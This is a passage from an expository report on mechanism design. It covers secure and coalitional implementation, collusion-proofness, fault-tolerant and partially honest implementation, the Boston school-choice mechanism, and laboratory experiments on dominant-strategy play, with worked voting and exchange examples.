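Bochet and Tumennasan (2020), in *Dominance of truthtelling and the lattice structure of Nash equilibria*, prove this for a large family of rules for dividing a fixed amount. The rules must be efficient, strategy-proof, and replacement monotonic. Replacement monotonicity means that if an agent changes its report and gets more, nobody else gets more. For the uniform rule and its weighted versions, the equilibrium divisions can all be ranked from best to worst, as in the example.

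Without a condition of this kind, honesty may not be best for everyone. Suppose Ines, Jon and Kai choose their hours in that order if Ines and Jon both report less than 2, and the uniform rule applies otherwise. If their ideals are 1, 1 and 2 and everyone is honest, Ines and Jon get 1 hour each and Kai gets the remaining 4. If all three report 2, each gets 2 hours, and neither Ines nor Jon can change this alone. Kai prefers this equilibrium to the honest outcome, but Ines and Jon would both gain by being honest together.

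Kurashita (2026), in *The lattice structure of the crawler*, extends the idea to people who exchange objects. Suppose the owners of parking spaces along a street want to swap them, and each has single-peaked preferences over the spaces. The crawler, a procedure that the economist Sophie Bade introduced in 2019, works as follows:

1. Go along the street from left to right until you find an owner whose favourite remaining space is the one they hold or lies to its left.
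2. Give that owner their favourite. They leave with it.
3. This may displace some people, namely those who held the space just taken or any space between it and the one the departing owner held. Each of them moves to the next remaining space on the right.
4. Repeat until everyone has left.

Like top trading cycles, the crawler is efficient and strategy-proof, and never leaves an owner worse off than before. Kurashita proves that every owner does at least as well when all report honestly as in any other equilibrium, and that every equilibrium is at least as good for each owner as keeping their original space.

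The equilibrium allocations also form a lattice. If we take any two of them and give each owner whichever of their two spaces they prefer, we get another equilibrium allocation. The same is true if we give each owner the space they like less. For example, suppose four owners form two pairs of neighbours, and each owner wants to swap with the other member of their pair. There are four equilibrium allocations, since each pair may or may not swap. If only the first pair swaps in one equilibrium and only the second in another, giving each owner the space they prefer produces the honest outcome, in which both pairs swap.

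Top trading cycles doesn't have these properties, even with only three owners. Suppose Tess, Uri and Vera own spaces 1, 2 and 3.

| Owner | Owns | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Tess | 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Uri | 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Vera | 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

If everyone is honest, Uri and Vera swap. But suppose Uri claims to like his own space best and Vera claims to like space 1 best. Then Tess and Vera swap. If only Uri tells the truth, Tess and Vera still point to each other's spaces and swap. If only Vera tells the truth, Uri keeps his own space and she again swaps with Tess. These reports are therefore an equilibrium, and Tess prefers it to honesty because she gets her favourite space. Uri and Vera would both gain by being honest together, at Tess's expense.

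Under the crawler, Uri can break this equilibrium alone. If he is honest while Vera still claims to want space 1, she takes it first. Tess then moves to space 2 and Uri moves to space 3, his favourite.

Kurashita's result means that someone who recommends honesty to all the owners isn't asking any of them to give up a better equilibrium. It doesn't make the crawler secure, since the owners may still get stuck in an equilibrium with no trade.

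### Can the agents talk?

Coalitional secure implementation assumes that any group that could break a bad equilibrium will do so. This is plausible for Ines and Kai, who need only one conversation, but less so for 101 voters. If they all vote for the car park, 51 of them have to switch to change the outcome. If the voters can't organise this, the designer has no guarantee against the bad equilibrium.

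Under a group strategy-proof rule, agents who agree to return to the truth can trust each other to keep the agreement, because once the whole group is honest, no member or smaller group can gain by lying again. Agreements to lie are often less stable. Nora and Sam, for example, would each gain by breaking theirs. *Immunity to Credible Deviations from the Truth* (Barberà, 2016) builds on this difference with a standard between individual and group strategy-proofness that rules out only credible agreements to manipulate.

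In the auction, however, the collusive agreement isn't fragile. Once Ann and Bob agree that he will bid 0, neither gains by breaking the agreement, because Bob can't profit by beating Ann's bid of 10 and Ann gets the object for nothing. Bossy rules are especially vulnerable to collusion because an agent can do someone a favour without losing anything and has no reason to go back on it.

Agents who talk to one another may also know their own group's preferences but not those of outsiders. Kivinen and Tumennasan show that such a group can sometimes profit by lying even under a group strategy-proof rule. In their example, three owners (here called Dora, Beth and Carol) use top trading cycles to exchange houses. Dora and Beth both value Carol's house at 10, each other's at 6 and their own at 1. Carol likes either Dora's or Beth's house best, and Dora and Beth think the two are equally likely.

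If everyone is honest, Carol swaps with the owner of her favourite house and the other woman keeps her own, so Dora and Beth each get 5.5 on average. But if Dora and Beth each claim to like the other's house best, they swap with each other and get 6 for certain, while Carol keeps her own house. Once Dora and Beth learn Carol's preferences, one of them will wish she had been honest, so checking one list of types at a time does not detect this lie.

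Kivinen and Tumennasan therefore propose robust group strategy-proofness. A rule has this property if no group can justify a joint lie. A group can justify one if each member, under some belief about everyone else's types, expects to gain from the lie and believes that her partners are of types that would agree to it for similar reasons. The uniform rule does not have this property. Among a broad family of rules for dividing a fixed amount, every rule that has it includes a designated person who takes whatever is left after the others are satisfied.

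The minimum demand rule for public goods is one rule that can pass. Suppose residents choose the size of a playground, share the cost equally and build the smallest size that anyone asks for. A resident who wants the smallest possible playground has no reason to join a group of liars, because she can get that size by reporting honestly. The others can therefore rule out partners of that type. A resident who wants the next-smallest size then has no reason to join either. If someone outside the group wants a smaller playground, the group can't make it any bigger, and if nobody does, she can get her favourite size by reporting honestly. If there are finitely many sizes, repeating this argument for each larger size shows that nobody is willing to join.

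A stricter test would also count lies that leave some members of the group indifferent, as Bob is when he helps Ann. *Robust group manipulation with indifferences* (Kivinen, 2025) finds that desirable rules often fail the strictest version of the test, but some pass an intermediate one.

Preventing collusion can make a mechanism with payments less efficient. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, studies a buyer who wants several identical units from sellers with unknown costs. If the sellers can exchange money and units among themselves, the buyer can prevent collusion only by offering a fixed price per unit. If they can't, the buyer has more options, but every group strategy-proof mechanism is inefficient and may result in no purchase.

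Acting together can hurt even people who share the same goal. *Behavioral strong implementation* (Hayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2023) discusses a group whose members all want to reach a long-term goal but can each resist only a few temptations. A mechanism can help by giving each person control over only a few outcomes, so nobody faces more temptations than they can resist. But if the members can act together, the group controls every outcome, and no mechanism can keep the temptations out of reach.

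### When the designer doesn't know who is talking

A designer who doesn't know which groups can form can't rely on them to remove bad equilibria, and has to worry that they will collude. Suh (1997), in *Double implementation in Nash and strong Nash equilibria*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of a mechanism whose Nash and strong Nash equilibria all produce the right outcomes. Such a mechanism works whichever groups can form. Agents play a Nash equilibrium if no groups can form, and a strong Nash equilibrium if every group can. If only some groups can form, any equilibrium that withstands them is still a Nash equilibrium, so its outcome is also right.

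The designer may also not know what the agents believe about each other's types. Guo and Yannelis (2020), in *Robust Coalitional Implementation*, require a mechanism to work whatever these beliefs are and whichever groups can form. It must have a good equilibrium that no group can upset, even if its members pool their information, and no bad equilibria, even if agents can only act alone.

Guo and Yannelis illustrate the difficulty with two residents who each value a public good at 0, 0.5 or 1 per unit. The designer adds the reported values to choose the number of units, and charges each resident half the square of their own report. This rule works whatever the residents believe, as long as they act separately. But if both values are 0.5, honest residents get 1 unit and each gains 0.375. If both claim a value of 1, they get 2 units and each gains 0.5. As with the fountain, no other mechanism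 can prevent this, because the lie involves everyone. The problem disappears if the only possible values are 0 and 1.

When the conditions for success do hold, each agent in Guo and Yannelis's general mechanism reports a type and chooses whether to blow a whistle. A whistle-blower also proposes a different way of choosing the outcome and names a whole number. If nobody blows the whistle, the mechanism applies the social choice function to the reported types. If several do, only one of their proposals can take effect, and its chance of doing so rises with the number its proposer named.

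The mechanism allows only proposals that no group would want if everyone were honest. But if lies would lead to the wrong outcome, at least one agent can gain by blowing the whistle. Whistle-blowing can't itself be an equilibrium, because the whistle-blower could always do better by improving the proposal or naming a larger number. This proves that implementation is possible, but few real institutions could use a mechanism that depends on people naming ever larger numbers.

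A designer who knows that all the agents can talk to one another may be able to achieve more. In another of Guo and Yannelis's examples, each of two residents has a type of 0 or 1, and each unit of the public good is worth the sum of the two types to each resident. The right choice is 0 units if the sum is 0, 2 units if it is 1, and 4 units if it is 2. Taking into account what they pay for the good, both residents always like the right choice best.

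Suppose that each resident, whatever their own type, is almost certain that the other has the opposite type. If one always reports 0 and the other always reports 1, they will always get 2 units. Each thinks this is almost certainly right, so neither has a reason to change. On the rare occasions when both types are 1, they should get 4 units instead. Guo and Yannelis prove that no mechanism can rule out this kind of mistake under all beliefs if the residents act separately. But if they can share what they know, they will discover that they both want 4 units and can get them by reporting truthfully.

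Bahloul, Doghmi and Ziad (2025), in *Double Implementation under Partially Honest and Fully Strategic Agents in Minority Coalitions*, consider a designer who expects only groups smaller than a majority to form. The authors look for mechanisms that give the right outcomes both in Nash equilibria and in equilibria that withstand every such group. These groups can't be relied on to break bad equilibria. In the park vote, for example, a minority is one voter, who can't do anything alone.

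| Approach | Which groups may form | Does it require dominant strategies? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure implementation | None | Yes |
| Coalitional secure implementation | All | Yes |
| Suh | Unknown to the designer | No |
| Guo and Yannelis, general mechanism | Unknown to the designer | No |
| Bahloul and colleagues | Minorities only | No |

When agents have no dominant strategies, wrong guesses about what others will do can still lead to bad outcomes. But Guo and Yannelis's mechanism suits a group of naive agents, because reporting one's true type without blowing the whistle is a best reply when everyone else does the same.

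Bahloul and colleagues give separate sufficient conditions for when there are at least three agents, all fully strategic, and for when a strict majority are partially honest and lie only if it benefits them. A partially honest majority would save the park, because those voters gain nothing by voting for the car park and so would vote honestly without having to talk to anyone.

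## When only some of the agents are strategic

Few rules achieve secure implementation, in large part because it allows for every agent being strategic. A designer may expect most agents to report the truth and only a few to work out what everyone else will do. Nishizaki therefore proposes k-secure implementation, where $k$ is the largest number of strategic agents the designer wants to allow for.

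His labels can mislead. He calls an agent "rational" if it plays a dominant strategy, and "boundedly rational" if it plays a best reply, which may be some other strategy. He likens boundedly rational agents to the economist Herbert Simon's satisficers, who settle for a choice that is good enough. In this report's terms, his boundedly rational agents are strategic, and his rational agents behave like naive ones, since naive agents report truthfully under any strategy-proof rule. However, his rational agents may report falsely if the false report is also dominant.

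A mechanism k-securely implements a social choice function $f$ if it meets two conditions for every list of true types $\theta$:

1. Some dominant strategies lead to $f(\theta)$.
2. Every Nash equilibrium in which at most $k$ agents depart from their dominant strategies leads to $f(\theta)$.

If $k = 0$, everyone plays a dominant strategy, and the designer only needs every combination of dominant strategies to give the right outcome. If $k$ equals the number of agents, $n$, the second condition covers every Nash equilibrium, and the requirement is the same as secure implementation. Each increase in $k$ adds equilibria that might give the wrong outcome, so the requirement gets stricter.

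### The k-rectangular property

Nishizaki proves that the direct mechanism k-securely implements a rule if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and has the k-rectangular property. To state the property, let $\theta$ be the true types and $r$ the reports. Choose a group $K$ of at most $k$ agents and one agent $i$ outside it. Suppose that

$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, t_{-i})\big) = u_i\big(f(r_i, t_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for all possible reports } t_{-i} \text{ by the others,}$$

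$$u_j\big(f(\theta_j, r_{-j})\big) = u_j\big(f(r)\big) \quad \text{for every agent } j \text{ in } K.$$

The first line means that agent $i$'s report is as good as the truth whatever the others do, so that report is a dominant strategy under a strategy-proof rule. The second means that each member of $K$ is indifferent between its report and the truth, given the others' actual reports. The property requires the outcome to stay the same if agent $i$ and all the members of $K$ switch to the truth together. If $K$ contains everyone, there is no agent $i$, and the second line alone must imply that $f(\theta) = f(r)$, which is the rectangular property.

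When telling the truth is each agent's only dominant strategy, agents outside $K$ are honest. The property then requires that up to $k$ lies, none of which leaves the liar worse off, do not together change the outcome.

When only one agent is strategic ($k = 1$), Nishizaki shows that the property is equivalent to non-bossiness in the utility sense. The second-price auction is bossy, so it lacks the property even with one strategic bidder. Top trading cycles, the median rule and the uniform rule all have the property in this case. Under top trading cycles, if two owners want to swap houses and one honestly points to the other's house, the other's only best reply is to point back, so the equilibrium without trade requires both to be strategic.

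The theorem covers only direct mechanisms. Nishizaki leaves open whether a more elaborate mechanism could succeed where the direct one fails when $k$ lies strictly between 0 and $n$.

### Seven voters

Suppose seven people choose by majority between a park and a car park, and six of them prefer the park. Nishizaki proves that majority rule gives the right outcome if

$$k < n_a - \frac{n}{2},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of voters who prefer the majority's option. Here the right-hand side is $6 - 3.5 = 2.5$, so the bound allows two strategic voters.

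We can also check each case directly. The table assumes that the voter who prefers the car park votes for it.

| Park supporters voting for the car park | Votes for park and car park | Winner | Could one of these supporters gain by voting honestly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 1 | Park | None to switch |
| 1 | 5 and 2 | Park | No |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | Park | No |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | Car park | Yes, the park would win 4–3 |
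| 4 | 2 and 5 | Car park | No, the car park would still win 4–3 |
| 5 | 1 and 6 | Car park | No |
| 6 | 0 and 7 | Car park | No |

Three false votes elect the car park, but they are not an equilibrium, because any of the three could get the park by voting honestly. Four false votes are an equilibrium with the wrong outcome, because no single voter can change the result. Majority rule therefore tolerates three strategic voters here, one more than the bound allows.

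The same gap appears for any odd number of voters. In a bad equilibrium, the wrong option must win by enough that no single vote can reverse the result, so the largest safe $k$ is $n_a - (n-1)/2$, one more than Nishizaki's bound. He motivates the bound with a case in which four of five voters prefer the same option and two of the four vote against it. He treats this as an equilibrium, but the wrong option wins only 3–2, so either of the two could reverse the result by switching. In the paper's 2026 version, Nishizaki gives a limit of $(n+1)/2$ for "specific environments". With seven voters this is four, which matches the direct count when all seven agree.

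The original bound still guarantees that the park wins if at most two of its supporters vote for the car park, whatever their reasons. The claim that three strategic voters are safe assumes that they predict one another correctly. If each of the three expects the park to win comfortably, they may all vote for the car park and regret it.

### When the designer doesn't know the majority

The limit depends on how many voters really prefer each option, which the designer is trying to find out. With seven voters, the exact count allows four strategic voters if the true split is 7–0, three if 6–1, two if 5–2, and one if 4–3. A designer who can't rule out a close split can be sure of the right outcome only if at most one voter is strategic.

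If she knows that at most two voters are strategic, she can learn something from the result. If the car park wins 6–1, at least four of its votes are honest, so a majority really prefers it. If it wins 5–2, two of its votes may come from park supporters, neither of whom can change the result alone, and voters may really prefer the park 4–3. If the votes form an equilibrium, a 4–3 win is better evidence of majority support than a 5–2 win, because each of the four winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so all four must prefer the car park.

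The designer could also add a second stage. *Designing binary social decisions* (Kirneva and Nuñez, 2023) proposes a mechanism in which everyone votes and then a random sample of voters are asked, one after another, to confirm the winner. If at least one of them confirms, the winner stands. Otherwise, a lottery decides. A park supporter who helped elect the car park would rather have the lottery than confirm it, so the second stage lets her act on her real preference. Kirneva and Nuñez prove that the mechanism fully implements majority rule, so the designer doesn't need to know the size of the majority. But no mechanism can securely implement majority rule, so this one can't both offer dominant strategies and rule out every bad Nash equilibrium.

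### Agents who may do anything

A strategic agent chooses a best reply, but *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) also allows for up to $k$ "faulty" agents who may do anything. The idea comes from computer science, where engineers design networks that keep computing correctly when some processors fail. A faulty agent may be confused, may want to wreck the mechanism, or may care about something the mechanism doesn't offer. Eliaz's example of the last is Israeli Arab voters who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home on election day because they wanted even more to punish Barak.

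In Eliaz's equilibrium, each agent's message must be a best reply no matter which $k$ or fewer of the others are faulty and what the faulty agents do, as long as the rest play their equilibrium strategies. Fault-tolerant implementation requires every such equilibrium to give a right outcome, even if up to $k$ agents depart from it. This is ordinary Nash implementation when $k = 0$, and it requires each agent's message to be a dominant strategy when $k = n - 1$. Nishizaki's scale is reversed, with dominant strategies at $k = 0$ and Nash equilibrium at $k = n$, because his $k$ is the maximum number of agents who may rely on guesses about others, while Eliaz's $k$ is the number of others whose behaviour an agent must not rely on.

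The second-price auction fails Eliaz's test even when all but one bidder is honest, because a faulty bidder who bids above everyone's value wins the object instead of the person who values it most.

Majority rule also fails. With the same seven voters and $k = 2$, the park wins if the non-faulty voters are honest, since two faulty voters can only reduce its lead to 4–3. But all seven voting for the car park is also an equilibrium in Eliaz's sense. Even if two of the other six switch, the remaining four give the car park a majority, so no park supporter has a reason to vote honestly. If $k = 3$, this equilibrium disappears, because three switches would leave the others tied and a park supporter would want to break the tie. But if three of the six park supporters are faulty and vote for the car park, it wins 4–3 even though everyone else votes honestly.

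Eliaz shows how a different mechanism can do better. It works when there are at least three agents, $k$ is less than $n/2 - 1$, and the rule satisfies two conditions. One is no veto power, which requires the rule to select an outcome if all the agents, or all but one, like it best. The other is k-monotonicity, which applies when a change in preferences makes the rule drop an outcome $c$. It requires that there be another outcome $b$ and a group of at least $k + 1$ agents who all liked $c$ at least as much as $b$ before the change, and that at least one of them now prefer $b$ to $c$.

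Majority rule with seven voters and $k = 2$ meets these conditions. In Eliaz's mechanism, each voter reports everyone's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a whole number. The mechanism then applies three rules:

1. If at least five voters give the same account and propose the outcome that majority rule prescribes for it, that outcome wins.
2. If exactly four do, their outcome still wins unless the other three agree on a different account and a different outcome. The mechanism accepts the three's proposal only if, by the four's own account, none of the three prefers it.
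3. In all other cases, the voter who named the largest number gets the outcome they proposed.

Suppose all seven voters falsely report that everyone prefers the car park. If two faulty voters propose the park instead, a third voter can join them and get it, because the majority has reported that all three like the park less. A park supporter who considers this possible therefore has a reason to stop lying. The same rule protects a truthful majority, because three dissenters could then get only something they really like no better. The rule requires three dissenters so that at least one of them isn't faulty.

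This mechanism tolerates two faulty voters however close the true split is, because the other five all report the same facts, including the preferences of the people they disagree with. This requires every voter to know what all the others want. Some bad Nash equilibria also remain. If all seven voters tell the same lie and each is sure that nobody is faulty, none of them can change the outcome alone. Eliaz concedes this, but argues that such equilibria are unlikely because each agent would need to know exactly what the others predict about the faulty ones.

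A designer may also not need the right outcome after every fault. *Safe Implementation* (2023) lets her specify which outcomes are acceptable in each situation and requires only that the outcome be acceptable if up to $k$ agents deviate.

### Agents who prefer honesty when it costs nothing

Bad equilibria under a strategy-proof rule depend on agents who tell lies that gain them nothing. Partially honest agents consider what the others will actually report, as strategic agents do, but lie only if it benefits them. Lying never benefits an agent under a strategy-proof rule, so they report truthfully, as naive agents do.

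Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, prove that one partially honest agent can be enough. If there are at least three agents who all know one another's preferences, a designer can then implement any rule with no veto power in Nash equilibrium. She doesn't need to know which agent is partially honest. Each agent reports everyone's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a whole number. If all the agents, or all but one, give the same account and propose the same outcome, and the rule prescribes that outcome for that account, the mechanism selects it. Otherwise, the agent who names the largest number chooses. The proof considers three cases:

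1. If everyone gives the true account, no single agent can change the outcome, and nobody wants to switch to a lie. This is an equilibrium with the right outcome.
2. If everyone gives the same false account, the partially honest agent can switch to the truth without changing the outcome, and prefers to. So this isn't an equilibrium.
3. If the agents aren't unanimous, at least $n - 1$ of them could take control by naming a larger number. None of them wants to only if the outcome is already a favourite of each. By no veto power, the outcome is then right.

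Suppose all seven voters claim that everyone wants the car park, and one partially honest park supporter then tells the truth. The car park still wins, but any other park supporter can now take control of the decision by naming a large number, so the false agreement does not last.

Like Guo and Yannelis's mechanism, this one relies on agents competing to name the largest number. Dutta and Sen avoid this competition when all the agents are partially honest and preferences satisfy a separability condition, which holds in standard models of exchange. Honesty is then strictly better than lying, whatever the others do. Implementation is harder with two agents than with three, and some restrictions remain even if both are partially honest. Lombardi and Yoshihara's *Partially-honest Nash implementation* (2020) characterises exactly which unanimous rules a designer can implement if she knows that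 at least one of three or more agents follows the maxim "Do not lie if you do not have to".

A strategy-proof rule has no bad equilibria if all the agents are partially honest. The working paper *Securely Implementable Social Choice Rules with Partially Honest Agents* (Saporiti, 2014) adds that one such agent is enough, but its example with three voters shows that it matters which agent this is. In a simplified version, two voters prefer the park and the third prefers the car park. If one of the park supporters is partially honest, she votes for the park, which gives the other a strict reason to do so too. But if only the third voter is partially honest, he votes for the car park, and the two park supporters may vote for it too, since neither can change the result alone.

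With more voters, one partially honest member of the majority isn't enough to rule out a bad equilibrium. If only one of the six park supporters in the group of seven is partially honest and the other five vote for the car park, the car park wins 6–1, and nobody can change this alone. At least three of the six must be partially honest, so at most three can be strategic. This is the same limit as before, because under a strategy-proof rule it makes no difference whether the honest voters are naive or only partially honest. One honest agent is enough in Dutta and Sen's mechanism because it lets others act on her dissent, whereas majority rule only counts her vote.

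Partial honesty and fault tolerance can also be combined. *Direct Implementation* describes a simple mechanism for at least five agents who are all averse to white lies, and shows that unanimous truth is then the only fault-tolerant prediction. The mechanism doesn't depend on who the agents are or what they prefer.

### Naive families and the Boston mechanism

So far, honesty has not hurt the naive agents, because truth is a best reply under any strategy-proof rule. Between 1999 and 2005, Boston's public schools assigned over 75,000 students using a rule that is not strategy-proof, known as the Boston mechanism. Each school first considers only the students who rank it first, and admits them in order of priority until it is full. Any remaining places go to students who rank the school second, and so on. These places are final, unlike the provisional places under deferred acceptance, so if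 a student's first choice rejects her, her second choice may already be full.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) describes a group of about 180 parents who met regularly to discuss school choice. The group advised its members either to put a good school with spare places first, or to put a popular school first and a less popular one second as a safe option. Meanwhile, nearly 20 percent of students ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second, and the mechanism left 27 percent of them without a place.

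Pathak and Sönmez model sincere families, who always report their true rankings, and sophisticated families, who choose best replies to everyone else's reports. In an example based on theirs, Hana, Felix and Lena apply to three schools with one place each. The priority order is Felix, Hana, Lena at Ash and Lena, Felix, Hana at Birch.

| Student | True ranking | Boston, all honest | Boston, Hana ranks Ash first | Deferred acceptance, all honest |
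|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Cedar | Ash | Ash |
| Felix | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch | Birch | Cedar |
| Lena | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash | Cedar | Birch |

If everyone is honest, Hana loses Birch to Felix, finds Ash taken and ends up at Cedar. She can do better by ranking Ash first, because she has priority over Lena there. Lena then tries Birch, where she has priority over Felix, but he already has the place. If Hana and Felix are sophisticated and Lena is sincere, this is the result in every equilibrium. Deferred acceptance would have given Birch to Lena.

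The naive check doesn't protect Lena. She would get her favourite school if the others were honest, so she sees no reason to lie. But Hana's lie pays when the others are honest, so Hana would find it even if she were naive. Lena is therefore wrong to assume that Hana is honest, and she would have done better to rank Birch first. A sincere student in Pathak and Sönmez's model is even more exposed than a naive one, because she stays honest without checking whether a lie would pay.

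Pathak and Sönmez's main theorem is that the equilibrium assignments under the Boston mechanism are exactly the assignments that are stable under altered priorities. Each school's top tier contains all the sophisticated students and the sincere students who rank it first. Below them are the sincere students who rank it second, then those who rank it third, and so on, with the school's own priorities kept within each tier. An assignment is stable if no student prefers to their own school one that has an empty place or has admitted someone with lower priority. In the example, Lena drops below Felix at Birch because she ranks it second.

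Each sincere student therefore gets the same place in every equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, but one is at least as good as any other for every student. In that equilibrium, each sophisticated student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance with honest reports. If a sincere student becomes sophisticated, she does at least as well in the best equilibrium as before, but no other sophisticated student does better. These results may explain why the leader of the parents' group spoke against replacing the mechanism. Earlier work by Haluk Ergin and Sönmez implies that if all the families had been sophisticated, none would have lost from a switch to deferred acceptance.

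Sincere students don't always lose under the Boston mechanism, because one who ranks a school first can get a place ahead of another sincere student who has higher priority but ranks it lower. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, study large random markets with coarse priorities, in which many students have equal claims to a place. They find that many students of both kinds, sincere and strategic, may prefer the Boston mechanism, and many of both kinds may prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups may benefit from being sincere if others know they are. For example, if two students have equal claims to a popular school and one is certain to apply there, the other may apply somewhere safer.

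## What experiments show about truthful play

Laboratory subjects often misreport even when honesty is a dominant strategy. In second-price auctions, few bid exactly what the object is worth to them. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac tested the pivotal mechanism, a strategy-proof rule for public projects. They found so little honesty that they concluded in 2000 that the mechanism didn't deserve further practical consideration.

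Subjects might misreport because they don't notice that honesty is dominant, or because they notice that some lies do equally well. In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) compared the pivotal mechanism, which has many bad equilibria, with a Groves mechanism that has none. If bad equilibria contribute to misreporting, subjects should play dominant strategies more often in the Groves mechanism.

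### A secure mechanism against an insecure one

The pivotal mechanism decides whether two people carry out a project. Each reports what the project is worth to them, which may be negative, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to at least zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the other person's reported loss from the change. In the experiment, the project was worth −6 to one person (the opponent) and 8 to the other (the supporter). If both are honest, it goes ahead and the supporter pays 6.

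Each person could choose from 25 reports. The table shows the points earned for two of each person's reports, with the opponent's points first.

| | Supporter reports 0 | Supporter reports 8 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent reports −15 | No project: 294, 182 | No project: 182, 182 |
| Opponent reports −6 (true) | No project: 294, 182 | Project: 210, 210 |

The reports −15 and 0 form a bad equilibrium. The opponent gets 294 points either way, and the supporter would have to report at least 15 to get the project, paying 15 for something worth 8. Compared with honest reporting, the opponent earns 84 points more and the supporter earns 28 fewer. Together they earn more, because neither pays the designer anything.

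Saijo and Yamato, two of the experimenters, count 625 possible pairs of reports in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation", 2007), of which 165 are equilibria where the project fails and 162 are equilibria where it goes ahead. Some of the 162 still give the wrong payments. For example, if the opponent reports −8, an honest supporter pays 8 instead of 6.

The Groves mechanism was the one in the shared fountain example, with ideal levels of 12 and 17 and again 25 possible reports for each person. Because the experimenters used whole numbers, a report one unit from the truth sometimes does as well as the truth, but a larger lie always does worse. If one person reports within one unit of the truth, the other does best only by reporting the exact truth, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest.

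The experimenters tested two mechanisms, each in one session at Tokyo Metropolitan University in 1998 and one at Purdue University in 2003, with 20 subjects per session. Subjects met a different person every round, for 8 rounds in Tokyo and 10 at Purdue, which gives 180 pairs of decisions per mechanism. To avoid confusing the subjects, the experimenters didn't explain the rules but gave them a payoff table to use in choosing a number from 1 to 25. Nobody told the subjects that there were two roles with different payoffs, so they had no reliable way to work out what the other person wanted.

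Under the Groves mechanism, both people played a dominant strategy in 146 of the 180 pairs (81 percent). Under the pivotal mechanism, both people did so in only 90 pairs (50 percent), even though each had two dominant strategies there because the experiment used whole numbers. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in six of the ten rounds, and at the 10 percent level in two more.

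However, subjects hardly ever settled on a bad equilibrium. Of the other 90 pairs under the pivotal mechanism, 60 were equilibria in which the project went ahead, and only one was an equilibrium in which it didn't. The project also failed in the remaining 29, which weren't equilibria. In total, it went ahead in 150 of the 180 pairs, and in the later rounds about nine pairs in ten were in equilibrium. Saijo and Yamato acknowledge that, judging by these data, the pivotal mechanism worked quite well in Nash equilibrium.

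Security thus predicted how often people would play dominant strategies, but its absence rarely led to the wrong decision about the project. The two mechanisms also differ in how many false reports earn as much as the truth. When the other person is honest, 11 of the opponent's 25 reports and 15 of the supporter's are best replies under the pivotal mechanism, while only the truthful report is a best reply under the Groves mechanism. This difference, rather than the absence of bad equilibria, may explain the higher rate of dominant play under the Groves mechanism.

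### Obvious strategy-proofness

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed that people miss dominant strategies when finding them requires reasoning case by case about what others might do. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first point where it and any alternative call for different moves, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if it gives every agent an obviously dominant strategy that leads to the right outcome.

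The second-price auction fails this test. If Ann bids her true value of 10, she may get nothing, but if she bids 9, she may win an object worth 10 for free. She can see that 10 is the better bid only by comparing the two bids against each possible bid by Bob.

The auctioneer could instead raise the price until only one bidder remains. When the price reaches 7, Ann gets nothing if she quits, and at worst nothing if she stays and plans to quit at 10. She can see that staying is better without thinking about Bob. If everyone is honest, both auctions give the object to the same person at the same price. But experimental subjects are more likely to quit at their true value in a rising-price auction than to bid it in a sealed auction, and Li's theory explains why.

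### Four ways to divide twenty units

In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested whether obvious strategy-proofness also helps under the uniform rule. Two people divide 20 units, and each loses one point for every unit between their share and their ideal. If both ideals are above 10 or both are below 10, each person gets 10. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets that ideal, and the other gets the rest.

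The experiment compared four mechanisms:

1. In the direct mechanism, both people report their ideals at the same time.
2. In the sequential mechanism, one person reports first, and the other sees this report before choosing.
3. In the feedback mechanism, both report at the same time, but each can see where the other's cursor is and what each possible report would earn. Only the final positions count.
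4. In the step-by-step mechanism, both start with 10 units and ask for one more, one fewer or the same. If one asks for more and the other for fewer, their shares keep moving in those directions, one unit at a time, until someone stops.

The step-by-step mechanism is obviously strategy-proof. Someone who wants 3 units should ask for one fewer at the start and continue until they have 3. Continuing never takes them further from their ideal, and stopping early never takes them closer. The mechanism is also simple on a finer scale that Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan proposed in 2023, because people need to plan only one step ahead. Moving one unit towards the ideal and then stopping is never worse than stopping now. In the direct mechanism, by contrast, someone with an ideal of 5 may earn anything from 15 to 20 points whether they report 4 or 5.

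The 160 subjects at Texas A&M University each used one mechanism for 12 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. They knew both players' ideals. The table shows how often subjects reported honestly, how often their report was a best reply to what their partner actually did, and how often the pair reached the right outcome.

| Mechanism | Honest reports | Best replies | Right outcome |
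|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35% | 71% | 49% |
| Sequential, first person | 35% | 61% | 54% |
| Sequential, second person | 37% | 86% | 54% |
| Feedback | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| Step-by-step | at most 46% | 62% | 44% |

Obvious strategy-proofness raised the rate of honest play but didn't improve outcomes. One reason is that the step-by-step mechanism requires many correct choices in a row. If the ideals are 4 and 16, both people must start in the right direction, neither may stop during the next five steps, and then at least one of them must stop. If each person made each choice correctly 90 percent of the time, the pair would succeed in only 28 percent of rounds, and the subjects succeeded in 20 percent.

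Participants had the most trouble with starting and stopping. Only 57 percent of first choices were in the right direction. Once people were moving towards their ideal, they correctly continued more than 90 percent of the time, but only 61 percent stopped when they reached it. Those moving away from their ideal stopped only 28 percent of the time, though everyone in this group had already made a mistake.

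Lying does less harm under the direct mechanism because many lies don't affect the outcome. If the ideals are 3 and 4, any two reports of 10 or less lead to the right division. Both people were honest in only 14 percent of pairs under this mechanism, but the reports formed an equilibrium in 47 percent. By comparison, about 12 percent of all possible pairs of reports are equilibria.

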